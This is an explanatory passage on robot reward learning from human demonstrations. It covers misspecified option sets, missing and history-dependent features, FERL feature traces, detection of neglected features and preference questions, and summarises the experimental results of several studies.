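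Freedman and colleagues simulated this in small grid worlds with lava. They measured *regret*, the reward a robot loses compared with one that has the correct list of the person's options. The average regret was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's real options plus a better one the person didn't have. It was 2.06 when the list included a better option but left out some of the real ones. In the worst case, the person had only bad paths and chose the least bad, which was the worst path on the robot's list. The robot inferred that the person liked lava and long routes, the opposite of the truth. An estimate of β would probably not have caught this error, since the choice looks rational for someone who likes lava.

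Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst errors less likely but doesn't prevent the peanut error, which the extra option caused. The averages are also largely due to a few extreme cases, since the median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch and one case reached 24.7.

### Absent, neglected and history-dependent features

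In the coffee example, the robot's reward has no feature for distance to people. Demonstrations cannot teach the robot a weight for a feature it lacks, so someone has to add the feature.

A feature can also be available but *underspecified*, which means that the demonstrations do not determine its weight. For example, the laptop may always have been at the far end of the table, or the person may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot then has a weight for the laptop but little evidence about what that weight should be, and the right additional demonstrations can provide that evidence.

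Other preferences need a feature that depends on history. Suppose a patient's measurements stay the same for four steps, and a doctor can give either of these sequences of doses:

| Sequence | Total dose | Total change between doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.786, 0, 0.786 | 1.572 | 2.358 |
| 0, 0, 0.786, 0.786 | 1.572 | 0.786 |

Each sequence contains two steps with no drug and two with the high dose. Without discounting, any feature that depends only on the current measurements and dose therefore has the same total in both sequences. A weighted sum of such features can't distinguish the sequences, so it can't express "do not change the dose abruptly".

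Estimated rationality may not reveal this either. If the doctor chooses between only these two sequences, the model gives each a probability of 50% for any weights and any β. The warning could appear if the doctor lowered the dose gradually despite some other drawback, such as a period of high blood pressure, because that choice would look irrational.

Adding the size of the dose change as a feature would fix this, but the state must then include the last dose. The York team tried to give a policy this kind of information with its "relative dose change." Inverse reinforcement learning can handle such features once someone has defined them. For example, the speed feature in the 2020 coffee experiments compares each position of the arm with the previous one.

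A cap on a total similarly needs the running total in the state, as in the budget methods.

### Teaching the missing feature directly

When β is low, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) has the person teach only the missing feature instead of giving more demonstrations, because a demonstration shows every preference at once. The method, FERL, uses *feature traces*. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

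The person doesn't have to provide any numbers, because the order of the positions is enough. A neural network φ learns to give earlier positions higher values, using the model

P(s is closer than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace with 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 such pairs. Training also pushes all starting points towards the same value and all end points towards the same value. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero, returns to the correction it could not explain, and updates the weight.

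One feature FERL learned was distance from a person, with a larger distance in front of the person than at their side. This is a realistic version of the feature the coffee robot lacked. A robot could not learn to avoid abrupt dose changes this way if each state included only the current dose, because a trace ranks individual states. Each state would also have to include the previous dose.

In a user study, 12 people taught three features to a simulated arm with ten traces each. The features they taught were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may find it harder to work out what the robot was missing, and a vague preference such as comfort has no obvious starting point for a trace.

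### Learning from raw inputs instead

One could object that nobody needs to pick features by hand, because a neural network can learn a reward directly from raw inputs, such as the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, and find the relevant features itself.

The usual reply is that a network needs many varied demonstrations to learn the right reward. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer paper on FERL by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), points out that many different rewards can explain the same demonstration. A person who steers a cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop or keep the cup upright, or may simply like curved paths. A network that can represent all these rewards may behave unpredictably in new places until it has enough demonstrations to distinguish between them.

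The 2021 experiments support this. On three tasks with a real arm, Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a network that learned from up to ten expert demonstrations. The network took as input 27 numbers describing the scene, plus the features the robot already had. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and its error fell as the data grew, while the network's error showed no such trend. FERL also did better than the network when it used features ordinary users had taught in simulation.

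Ten demonstrations are very few for a neural network, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might disappear with more. When people had to teach every feature from scratch, FERL still did better most of the time, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices. FERL also depends on the choice of inputs. Training on positions and orientations together proved surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations, so the published results use one or the other.

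Raw inputs do not remove the problem of correlated features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied rewards learned from people's choices between behaviours. Irrelevant features, noisy choices and missing parts of the state all made the learned reward worse. Policies trained on such a reward tended to move into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

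Changing the scene can help. In an experiment from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a laptop and a cup stood in the same area. When people corrected only the robot's movements, none of the networks learned that the laptop mattered rather than the cup. When people moved the laptop away instead, one of the networks learned a feature close to the true one. The two layouts in the coffee example differ in the same way, and separating the laptop from the person exposed the mistake there.

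Another approach uses general knowledge to narrow down which rewards could explain the demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify which parts of the raw state matter, based on the person's instruction, and training discourages the reward from depending on the rest. This makes it easier to learn from few demonstrations, but if the language model wrongly marks distance to people as irrelevant, that feature is missing again.

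### Finding neglected features from their variation

When a feature is available but underspecified, the robot may be able to detect this from the demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(x) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(x) + …)

These are reward weights, so the formula has no minus sign. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, its β is zero and its weight drops out. The demonstrations are then equally likely whether or not the person cares about the laptop.

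The method relies on people keeping a feature steady when they attend to it. If the cup's tilt is almost the same in ten demonstrations but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 50 centimetres, the person probably attended less to the laptop. To decide how much variation is normal, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to a feature and others who ignored it. The robot finds the set of neglected features that best fits the observed variation, tells the person which features they are, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

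The robot has to ask because a person who doesn't care about the laptop produces the same variation as one who forgot it. The test can also fail if the laptop is in the same distant place every time, because its distance might then hardly vary, and the robot could mistake that for careful attention. The test only covers features on the robot's list, so it would not have revealed that the coffee robot lacked a feature for people.

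In simulation, the robot learned the true reward faster from targeted requests than from requests about randomly chosen features, whichever of the four features the demonstrator had neglected. However, the simulated people followed the same probability model as the robot, which makes the task easier than it would be in a home.

The study with a real arm gave less decisive results. Twelve people gave three further demonstrations per task under each of three conditions. The next table shows how much these demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test paths.

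| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was statistically significant but small, and most of it came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot gave them more weight on that feature and less on the others. Without this reweighting, the result was −0.017, about the same as with no guidance. When the researchers applied the reweighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation was still useful, because without it the robot would have had no good reason to assume that people were attending to the named feature.

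People who only watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified what it had failed to learn. Even so, five participants preferred this condition, the same number as preferred the explanation. The named feature was always the right one, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

### Asking which of two paths is better

Someone who found it hard to control a feature in the first demonstrations may find it hard again in later ones. In October 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* replaced the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot shows two simulated paths, and the person picks the better one. The robot chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible.

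The ordinary version of this method starts from the weights inferred from the demonstrations, which works poorly for neglected features. If the demonstrations wrongly suggest that distance to people hardly matters, the first few answers only correct that mistake. The new method keeps the estimates for well-demonstrated features, discards those for neglected ones, and sets the weights of features that a language model labels irrelevant close to zero. The most informative questions are then mostly about the neglected features.

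Across 20 simulated cases, this beat the ordinary version by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In that case, a robot carried a kitchen utensil, and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at that person.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulation this helped at first, but when only one feature was neglected, the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. Answers based only on distance to people don't show how to trade that distance off against the other features, and the weight on distance eventually grew while the weights on the other features shrank.

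In a study with 12 people and ten questions per task, the corrected starting point and the explanation each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8, while the people who guided the arm in the earlier study rated theirs at 31.7. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 versus 24.2, was not significant.

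This study again gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to work out the list itself and sometimes classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. It then discarded a good estimate and had a worse reward until enough answers replaced the lost information.

The questions used simulated paths because a real arm can't safely perform every path the robot asks about. If the questions showed only safe paths, the robot would get no answers about the behaviour that people most want to rule out. Merker and colleagues cite work in which reward models trained on such data gave too much reward to behaviour that people reject.
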